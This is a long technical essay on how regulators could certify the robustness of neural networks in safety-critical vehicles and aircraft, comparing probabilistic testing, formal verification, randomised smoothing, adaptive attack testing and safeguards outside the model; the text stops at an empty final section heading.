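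Let y be the correct answer for input x. A model f is worst-case robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

It is probabilistically robust at x if

P_{δ∼μ}[f(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ,

where μ is the distribution of disturbances and ρ is the tolerated failure probability. A single harmful δ breaks the first condition, however unlikely it is. The second condition depends on how often harmful disturbances occur, so it has no meaning until someone specifies μ.

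Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two with a single number, q. They take the model's loss ℓ, which is high when the model is badly wrong, and calculate

(E_{δ∼μ}[ℓ(f(x + δ), y)^q])^(1/q).

At q = 1, the measure is the average loss under random disturbances. As q grows, it gives more weight to the worst disturbances, and in the limit it depends only on the worst one. Suppose the loss is 10 for one disturbance in a thousand and zero for the rest. The measure is then 0.01 at q = 1, about 5 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100.

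The choice of q can change which model looks better. On CIFAR-10 at q = 1, Rice and colleagues measured a loss of 0.453 for an ordinary network and 0.733 for an adversarially trained one. At q = 10, the ordinary network had the higher loss, 0.841 compared with 0.734.

Plain random sampling fails at high q because it rarely finds the harmful disturbances that dominate the result. At q = 1,000, sampling 500 random disturbances produced an estimated loss of 1.2 for the ordinary network. Rice and colleagues' method, which starts with random disturbances and gradually favours those with a higher loss, produced an estimate of 5.0.

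A certifier would find it hard to choose q, since no value of q corresponds to a failure rate. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the tolerance ρ and reports the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under at least 1 − ρ of the disturbances. With ρ = 1% and noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, the paper's training method scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training. The accuracy of the paper's method under a worst-case attack was 0.7%.

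That result would count heavily against the model if an attacker were assumed, but it is irrelevant here. The 1% tolerance matters because it is ten million times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

### How many trials a bound needs

The 3/n rule for failure-free trials comes from a short calculation. If the true probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

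(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

A single failure does not make the claim impossible, but it raises the number of trials to about 4.7/p.

| Limit p | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

To show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. A thousand computers that each simulate flights a thousand times faster than real time would need about four months, but they would only bound the failure rate in the simulator.

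The trials also have to be independent. Because successive video frames are not independent, the manufacturer should define a trial as a whole encounter or landing, with newly sampled conditions for each trial.

Engineers can reduce the hours of testing needed by combining two systems. If a camera fails once in 100,000 hours and a radar once in 10,000, both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, provided their failures are independent. Showing the two rates separately takes 330,000 failure-free hours, while showing the combined rate directly would take three billion. But if heavy rain disables both once in a million hours, the true rate is a thousand times higher than the calculated one. The independence claim therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the two rates.

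### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA, short for "Robustness Measurement and Assessment", tries to avoid these huge samples by extrapolating. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for safety certification and explicitly assume random disturbances with no attacker. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. Draw about 1,000 random disturbances that change no pixel by more than ε.
2. Run the model on each disturbed copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any label other than its original answer.
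3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values, to check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution.
4. If they do not, transform each confidence s into (s^λ − 1)/λ, or ln s if λ = 0, and test again. This is the Box-Cox transformation, and standard software chooses λ. If the values still fail the test, stop without a result.
5. Calculate the mean m and standard deviation σ. For a confidence threshold c, transformed in the same way if necessary, the robustness score is Φ((c − m)/σ).

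The score estimates the probability that the model does not give a wrong answer with a confidence of c or more. Levy and Katz set c at 60%, reasoning that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is lower.

The 60% threshold can leave many errors uncounted. In one of their examples, the highest wrong confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 96%. But the model outputs any label with more than 50% confidence, so it misclassifies at least 49% of the disturbed copies. The score is reasonable only if the product warns someone or stops whenever confidence is below 60%. In emergency braking, the driver has no time to respond to a warning, so a certifier should count every missed pedestrian as a failure.

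Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images produced normally distributed confidences without the transformation. Even with it, RoMA gave no result in 18% of cases in one experiment and 10% in another. The average score leaves these cases out, and nobody knows whether they are the dangerous ones. The estimated failure probability also varied by category, with 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks, so a certifier should ask for separate figures for, say, pedestrians and cyclists.

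Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method from one image to a whole category. gRoMA draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values is likely to be from the true mean:

P(|average − true mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/w²).

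Here w is the width of the range that must contain every value. In a test with 100 images per category, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The stated probability that a score was wrong by more than five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category.

This bound is weaker than it looks, because a score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so w should be 1. With n = 100 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is then 1.21, which gives no information because a probability can never exceed 1. Levy and colleagues obtained the smaller figure by setting w to ten standard deviations of the measured scores. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no score can cross, and a sample of 100 cannot establish them. gRoMA also skips images that the model gets wrong before any disturbance, and this network's accuracy on undisturbed images was 93.7%.

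### Comparison with exact counts

For very small networks, a program can calculate the exact share of disturbances that cause a failure by dividing the input space into regions and proving whether each one is safe. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with this method, called Exact Count. On six small synthetic networks, their results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and Exact Count took between three and a half minutes and about an hour.

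The true failure rates in these six cases ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%. An error of one percentage point is small compared with those rates, but ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Exact Count timed out after 24 hours on all five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

The comparison therefore supports RoMA as a quick way to measure common failures, but provides no evidence about rare ones, which RoMA estimates entirely from the tail of the normal distribution.

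### Extrapolating the tail

A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is usually a little more than three standard deviations above the mean. RoMA's estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape far beyond the measured values.

Suppose one disturbance in a million, perhaps a streak of glare in an unlucky place, makes the model fail, while all others produce normally distributed confidences. A sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing it. RoMA could then estimate the failure probability at 10⁻⁹ when the true value is a thousand times higher. The Anderson–Darling test would not detect the error because the sample would not include the disturbance that causes the failure.

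Even if the distribution is exactly normal, 1,000 samples leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 4% either way. At six standard deviations, that uncertainty alone can move the estimated tail probability between roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, "falsely certifying an unsafe system". If the normality test fails, they suggest redefining the disturbances until the results become normal, or counting every case. With language models, for example, random typing errors often fail the test, so a developer could switch to synonym substitutions, which usually pass. But a model that copes with synonyms may still fail on typing errors. A manufacturer should choose disturbances because they occur in use, and use another method if those disturbances fail the normality test.

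### The proposed braking certificate

Levy and Perl apply RoMA and gRoMA to an emergency braking system. The authority sets a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divides it among glare, scratches and sensor noise. The developer samples images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, disturbs them and runs gRoMA. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁹. The case study reports no measured failure rate.

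The limit is a rate per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. Converting one to the other depends on how many images the camera takes, how long each disturbance lasts and how many wrong frames it takes to prevent braking. The case study compares the two numbers without converting them.

The other problem is the size of the sample. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate it in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, with scores between 0 and 1, the answer is

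n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a million images a second, the testing required by Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would give the same confidence after only 4.6 billion trials without a failure, so Hoeffding's inequality is unsuitable for such a small limit. Levy and Perl do warn that the inequality is conservative.

Their two-stage structure is still useful with other statistics. If an authority publishes the limit and the disturbances in advance, it is harder for a manufacturer to adjust either after seeing the results. Outsiders can also repeat the test without access to the model's weights.

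### Searching for the most likely failure

Random tests rarely find rare failures, so engineers also search for them. The search may use the same mathematics as an attack, but its purpose is to find a weakness before it causes a failure by chance in use.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They tested ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

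In a simulation, a learning algorithm chooses the random events at each step, while the collision avoidance system responds as it would in flight. If dₜ is the event at step t and sₜ the situation at that moment, the algorithm tries to maximise

Σₜ log P(dₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

The search algorithm gets a higher score for likely events and a penalty if the aircraft miss each other by a wide margin. It repeats the simulation many times and concentrates on the choices that led to high scores.

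A failure caused by one violent event may be more likely than one caused by a series of mild events. If a violent gust has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it is about 17 times more likely than ten successive mild disturbances with a probability of 30% each, because 0.3¹⁰ is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The search would report the gust first. An attack on the model would not take these probabilities into account and might produce a sequence that no aircraft will ever meet.

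When the events have separate probabilities, as in this example, the total failure probability is at least that of the sequence found. If the sequence's probability exceeds the limit, the system fails certification without further trials. A probability below the limit is not enough for the system to pass, since many less likely sequences may add up to a large risk. Finding no failures is not enough either, since the search may have missed them.

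Later work extended adaptive stress testing to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it is meant to replace, by searching for encounters in which only one of them fails. A certifier could ask for the same comparison after a software update. Julian and colleagues' runway experiment also used adaptive stress testing, but it altered the images with computed pixel changes. If no attacker is assumed, the search should instead vary sun, rain, dirt and vibration. Its results will be only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to those conditions.

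### Adversarial robustness as a predictor

Some researchers have proposed measuring the reliability of a prediction by its distance from the nearest adversarial example. Scher and Trügler show why this can mislead. Suppose one image has a single decision boundary two standard deviations of noise away, which random noise crosses 2.3% of the time. Another image has boundaries in ten perpendicular directions, each 2.5 standard deviations away. Its nearest adversarial example is further away, but noise crosses at least one boundary about 6% of the time.

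The distance also ignores the direction of the disturbances, which matters for glare and vibration. In experiments on two small data sets, of flower measurements and radar signals, Scher and Trügler found that the two measures ranked some of the same predictions differently. The measures agreed best at a particular noise strength, but that strength depended on the classifier, and real disturbances would match it only by chance.

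Adversarial training is a separate matter, because it changes the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves resistance to random noise "for free" and outperforms most methods designed for that purpose. They count only images that the model classified correctly before the noise. Multiplying their figures by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all CIFAR-10 images that the model gets right and keeps right:

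| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Right and stays right, noise radius 0.03 | Right and stays right, noise radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| With attacked images | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

With weak noise, the adversarially trained model is clearly the worst, because its lower ordinary accuracy causes more errors than its robustness prevents. With strong noise, it is the best of the three. The model trained on Gaussian noise also scored about 80% in the strong uniform-noise test, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.3%, but it did worse than the adversarially trained model when the test noise was also Gaussian.

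Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including images that the model had misclassified from the start. Leaving these images out is reasonable when comparing robustness alone, but a certifier should include them, since a pedestrian whom the system fails to see in perfect conditions is still at risk.

Adversarial training also performs best when the test is random noise. In experiments by Ford and colleagues and by Engstrom and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast and did little for rotated images. Newer methods try to preserve more of the model's ordinary accuracy. One in Zhang and colleagues' comparison reached 86.4% ordinary accuracy with similar resistance to noise, but took about five times as long to train as standard adversarial training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that few methods aim directly at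 probabilistic robustness, and that only adding random perturbations during training gives almost no worst-case robustness.

A certifier who assumes no attacker should therefore neither require adversarial training nor accept it as evidence. The manufacturer can still use it if it improves the model's performance in the glare, rain and dirt of the domain where the model will operate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

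The bound on failure probability applies only inside the approved domain, so the system has to detect when it leaves that domain. Levy and Perl propose an onboard monitor that switches to a "minimum risk" manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping, when conditions go beyond those the certificate covers.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of ordinary ones. More than 99% of its alarms are then false, and at 30 frames a second it raises about 18 alarms a minute. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row would remove many false alarms, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 m each second.

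The certifier should ask for the detector's rates of missed and false alarms, measured in conditions that the developers did not use to build it, because a detector tuned on fog may miss smoke. The certifier should also ask for evidence that the fallback works in the conditions that trigger it, since stopping suddenly in thick fog can cause a collision.

A detector does not help with failures on familiar images. TaxiNet failed at a crossing on its own runway, well within its intended conditions, and only testing there could reveal the failure.

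### Monitoring in service

Years of service data cannot confirm a very low failure rate. After a million hours without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 3,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. But service data can show much sooner whether the assumptions behind the approval hold.

In the braking example, the manufacturer assumed low sun in 2% of encounters. If 60 of the first 1,000 recorded encounters have low sun, the true share is probably about 6%, three times the assumed one. The total risk would then rise from 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, still within the limit but with little margin. The manufacturer should also record events more common than accidents, such as late detections, sudden changes in the model's answer and detector alarms. An increase in any of these can reveal a worn lens or a new type of road marking before anyone is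 hurt.

Levy and Perl would repeat the certification test after every significant update, against the same limit and the same disturbances. If a model fails, its developers retrain it on the conditions that caused the failure and try again. But repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test run at 95% confidence. If the developers submit 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The certifier should therefore see the results of every attempt, and each new version should be tested on cases its developers have not seen.

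## What to require of the model when an attacker is assumed

An attacker who can reach the model's input will look for the rare image that makes it fail, so a low failure rate under random disturbances is not enough. The certifier can ask for evidence about the model itself, or for a system that stays safe even when the model is wrong. Valentin would instead rely on restricting access and leave the model's own defences out of certification. His reasons were defensible in 2022, but some are much less convincing now.

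### What each defence lets a manufacturer claim

Adversarial training changes how the model learns. For each training image, a program searches the norm ball for the change that increases the model's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. With θ for the weights, training looks for

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Finding the maximum is too hard for a large network, so the program uses the worst change it can find. The manufacturer can report the model's accuracy under the attacks tried. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out that this figure is only an upper limit on the model's real robustness. (ℓp is the general name for norms such as L2 and L-infinity.) The reported accuracy can fall whenever someone invents a better attack.

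Formal verification leaves the model as it is and tries to prove that no change within the norm ball alters a particular answer. A simple verifier lets each pixel vary by up to ε and calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron in the first layer can take, then does the same for each later layer until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete.

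The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons each produce a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The verifier computes a range from −0.2 to 0.2, even if the two values are always equal. Better verifiers track such relationships. If the result is still unclear, they split the problem into cases and try again. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

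Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and gives the label that wins the most votes. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. No change with an L2 norm below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.32.

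The shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, the certified radius is about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence. Allowing only a one-in-a-billion chance of error reduces it only to about 0.51. Computing time is the bigger obstacle, because testing 1,000 copies of each image at 30 images a second requires 30,000 evaluations a second. Using 100 times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence.

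The fourth defence limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that its list of scores F can change for each unit of change in the input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Engineers build each layer with a known Lipschitz constant, usually 1, and multiply these constants to get an upper limit on the constant for the whole network. A certificate for an image then takes no more computation than an ordinary answer. But the method restricts the choice of network. Brau and colleagues explain that the attention layers in transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many vision models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older designs.

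| Defence | What the manufacturer can claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The attacks it tried failed on a stated share of test images | No guarantee against other attacks |
| Formal verification | No change in the norm ball alters the answer on stated images | Slow, and does not make the model any more robust |
| Randomised smoothing | The same, with a stated confidence | Many evaluations for each image |
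| Bounded Lipschitz constant | The same, even for new images in service | Lower accuracy and fewer suitable designs |

### A small certificate

Suppose the driverless shuttle's sign classifier has L = 1 in the L2 norm. For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, it gives "stop sign" a score of 0.90 and "speed limit", the runner-up, a score of 0.55. A change δ can move the whole list of scores by at most ‖δ‖. In the worst case it lowers the first score and raises the second by equal amounts, which narrows the gap by √2 · ‖δ‖. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

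‖δ‖ < (0.90 − 0.55) / (1 × √2) ≈ 0.25.

A change as large as the certified radius, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, alters each value by about one step on the 256-step scale. The certificate covers this faint change but not a white sticker that fills a single black pixel, because changing three colour values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of √3, or 1.73, seven times the certified radius.

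The certificate depends on an accurate value of L. If the software calculates 0.5 when the true constant is 1, the certified radius is twice what it should be and the certificate is false. According to Brau and colleagues, a common method of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too low. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found serious flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. A certifier should ask who checked the certification software and how they checked it.

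### The case for leaving these defences out

Valentin's first objection to formal guarantees is that each one covers only a tiny share of all possible images. If each of an image's d values lies between 0 and 1, an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, which fills a share 0.2^d of the space of images. For the 128-pixel runway picture, that share is about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰, so a manufacturer could certify billions of images and still cover almost none of the space.

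He also objects to the shape of the ball, which is a poor description of both natural disturbances and a real attacker's options. It includes many changes that would never occur, so proofs tend to succeed only for tiny values of ε. He knew of proofs for rotations and other meaningful changes, but found them severely limited.

His last objection was that verification takes too much computation. He cited the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in which 12 teams tried to prove or disprove properties of networks in nine sets of tasks. The networks included a collision avoidance system with 300 neurons and a CIFAR-10 image classifier that he estimated was between a tenth and a thousandth of the usual size. The proofs for the classifier allowed each pixel value to change by 1/255, a single step. He concluded that verification was not yet feasible for most vision tasks.

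He thought defences without a proof, such as adversarial training, might help, but he could not see what a general requirement for them could reasonably include.

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) took a different view in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse that placed adversarial robustness "at the heart of the certification process". They were thinking mainly of noise, sensor faults and other abnormal inputs, and treated robustness as part of the evidence that software performs its intended function.

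### The volume argument

Almost all possible 128-pixel pictures look like static, and no working camera will ever produce them. Valentin partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that real images also occupy a tiny share of the space. A guarantee has to hold around the images that occur. The ball around a real image can be small compared with the whole space, as long as it contains everything the attacker could make from that image.

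Mangal and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define verified robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate. For images from a distribution D, and for any attacker limited to changes of size ε,

accuracy under attack ≥ verified robust accuracy on D.

To prove this, suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ. The true label stays the same, because the theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. If the model classifies x correctly and has a certificate there, it also classifies x + δ correctly, whichever δ the attacker chose. The attacker can therefore succeed only on images that the model misclassifies or has no certificate for. The result does not depend on how much of the input space the balls fill.

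The theorem reintroduces the i.i.d. assumption, since the certifier has to estimate verified robust accuracy from a sample of D. If a sign classifier has certificates for 90% of daytime images but only 40% at dusk, an attacker can wait for dusk. The certifier should therefore ask for separate figures for different conditions in the operational design domain. A vehicle can also calculate a certificate for each image in service and slow down when the certified radius is too small. This is practical for a network with a known Lipschitz constant, but formal verification is usually too slow.

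### The mismatch with real attacks

The objection to the shape of the ball is harder to answer. Mangal and colleagues defend norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement, because a model whose answer depends on an invisible change must be using features unrelated to the task. Also, no one can write a formal rule for which images look alike to a person. A second network could judge the likeness, but the attacker might fool both networks at once.

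Robustness in a norm ball is not a minimum requirement for some threat models. It is a minimum if malicious software can alter the camera stream, because the attacker can then make every change in the ball. An attacker with a sticker can make almost none of those changes, but can make others that lie far outside the ball. A model might therefore fail the norm-ball test and still classify a sign correctly with any sticker that fits on it, or pass the test and misclassify a sign with a sticker. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, training against pixel changes did not help with rotated images, which also counts against treating the norm ball as a general foundation.

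Mangal and colleagues point to a partial solution, which is to describe a rotation by its angle and apply the same mathematics to the angle instead of the pixels. The verification competition now includes tasks of this kind. In one set, the verifier has to show that a classifier keeps its answer when an indoor camera moves by about 10⁻⁵ m, a hundredth of a millimetre. Camera movement is a realistic change to test, but this distance is unrealistically small.

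Another set of verification problems connects the network under test to a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead. Only five numbers control each picture, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks that the tested network's distance estimate stays close to the requested distance over a range of those numbers. Such a proof can cover large changes in appearance, but only those the generator can produce, so it would not apply to a sticker unlike anything in the generator's training data.

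### Verification in 2026

Much of the cost objection is now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. A tool decides a task by proving the property or by finding a counterexample within the time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94% of the tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four of the 24 sets show how much depends on the type of network:

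| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Digits and small photographs | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

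The larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, the smallest of a widely used family of image classifiers. Verifiers had 100 seconds for each of these tasks. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the tasks, had already removed images that a basic method could verify, so the 80% success rate understates what verification can do on ordinary test images. But the images are only 32 × 32 pixels. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so we can infer little from them about the transformers in current products.

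Competition scores can mislead a certifier. Valentin wrote that in 2021 some tool had verified 100% of the samples in every set, but Mangal and colleagues cite up to 80% for a small ResNet in the same competition. The scoring may explain the difference. Under the 2026 rules, the best tool in each set scores 100 even if it leaves tasks undecided, as happened with CIFAR-100. A manufacturer should report how many properties its verifier proved, disproved and left undecided, and the certifier should count the undecided ones as failures.

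Networks trained to be easy to verify fare better, but they are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and permitted change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
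| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks score well over 95% on CIFAR-10, so the main drawback of a certificate for networks of this size is now the accuracy lost in training rather than computing time. Nobody would approve a sign reader that misreads one clear sign in six. A product with a narrower task should do better than these networks, but the manufacturer has to show that it does.

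Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and the winner once. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a real counterexample. The organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

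Until then, the certifier should ask for results from two verifiers written by different teams. This need not be expensive. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it decided 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right or that nobody has already altered the image. If an attacker has moved an image well into the wrong class, the model can certify the wrong answer. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every image the same label receives a certificate every time.

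The criticism is correct, but it applies more to careless claims than to a well-written requirement. Suppose the threat model limits the attacker to changes of at most ε, and the image the model receives has a certified radius larger than ε. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball, so the model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the attack, and the certifier can measure such errors with ordinary tests. This is why verified robust accuracy counts only correct answers.

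Cullen and colleagues have a stronger argument where the limit on the attacker is a guess. If the attacker can exceed ε, the reasoning fails, and an operator who trusts the word "certified" may have dropped other precautions. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing which regions contain no adversarial examples and so need not be searched. A product that calculates certificates in service should therefore not disclose them.

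Certified robustness can also vary greatly between networks that look equivalent. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices made during training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. With ε = 0.007, a verifier could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

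On pictures of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points and usually about six. Some of that smaller spread may be due to chance, since a test with 100 images can easily be off by five points, but chance in the test cannot explain the spread on handwritten digits. Le and Cao used ordinary training, so the results do not show how much networks trained for verification would vary.

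A manufacturer can reasonably train ten networks and pick the one with the best certified result, as long as it measures the final figure on new images, because a certifier approves one network with fixed weights. In research that compares training methods, it is fair to object to this selection. The ranking of the networks held up well on a second set of digits, with a correlation of at least 0.97, but on the Mars pictures the correlation fell as low as 0.31. A certificate also cannot carry over to a retrained network, even if the design, data and accuracy are unchanged.

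### Testing with adaptive attacks

Without a proof, the evidence for a defence is that attacks on it failed, which is convincing only if the attackers tried hard. Cullen and colleagues describe defences that worked only until attacks improved. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so attackers began to use many small steps. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's outputs, seemed to stop those until new attacks defeated it. Tramèr and colleagues also broke 13 defences, and Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. Brau and colleagues add that some defences failed against attacks that were merely better tuned.

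Suppose the shuttle has a detector that gives each image x′ a suspicion score s(x′) and raises an alarm above some threshold. A standard attack tries only to fool the sign classifier, and the detector may catch 95% of the results. An adaptive attacker instead looks for the image in A(x), the set of images the attacker can produce from scene x, that maximises

ℓ(f(x′), y) − λ · s(x′).

λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm, and the attacker can try many values. If one of them yields a sticker that fools the classifier and keeps the score below the threshold, the 95% figure gives no assurance against this attacker.

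A written threat model largely answers Valentin's doubt about what to demand of defences without a proof. Within its limits on the attacker, an assessor should check the following:

- The testers attacked the complete system, with every detector and filter running.
- They kept adding search steps and new starting points until the success rate stopped rising.
- They counted an image as broken if any attack worked on it. Two attacks that break 10% and 12% of images may together break 22%.
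- They also ran each attack with no limit on the size of the change. It should then succeed almost every time, and if it does not, the attack itself is faulty.
- A transfer or query attack did no better than the white-box attack. If it did, the defence is probably hiding the model's gradients.
- People other than the defence's inventors ran the tests, and the report states their working time, computing budget and use of AI agents.

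When an adaptive test finds no successful attack, it shows that people with certain skills and resources did not find one in a certain time. This is useful evidence for the time and expertise entries in a feasibility rating, but it does not give a failure probability. Like that rating, the test needs repeating when a much better attack or AI agent appears.

### Safeguards outside the model

The shuttle can carry a map of stop signs instead of relying only on its camera, so that a person who hides a sign must also falsify the map. Two cameras with separately trained networks give much less protection, because an attack designed for one network may also fool the other. A radar and a camera share fewer weaknesses, but the manufacturer should still test one attack against both at once.

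The rule for handling disagreement between the camera and the map matters as much as the sensors. If the shuttle stops whenever the camera detects a stop sign or the map shows one, an attacker has to defeat both to make it run a stop sign, but needs only one fake sign to make it stop needlessly. The threat model should state which of these failures is worse.

Plausibility checks reject outputs that make no physical sense, but they can miss errors that build up gradually. Suppose the shuttle also uses a camera to keep its lane, and ignores any estimate of its sideways position that jumps by more than 5 cm between images. At 30 images a second, an attacker who shifts the estimate by 5 cm per image can move it 1.5 m in one second without triggering the check. Comparing the camera's estimate with data from a motion sensor that the attack cannot influence would reveal the drift.

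For some systems, engineers can correct every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance system in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The original system looks up its advice in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of that table takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A small neural network can reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and the safety net is a second, much smaller table that stores the correct advice for the entries the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

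The combination gives the right advice at every point of the grid that the original table is based on, but the guarantee is weaker between those points. An earlier version by other researchers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check each box as a whole.

A safety net needs a known correct answer for every input. Listing those answers is not feasible for a camera system, because even the 128-pixel runway picture has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions at 256 grey levels. A safety net also cannot detect false inputs. If a forged signal puts the other aircraft in the wrong place, the system will give the correct advice for that false position.

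### When to demand a certificate, an adaptive test or neither

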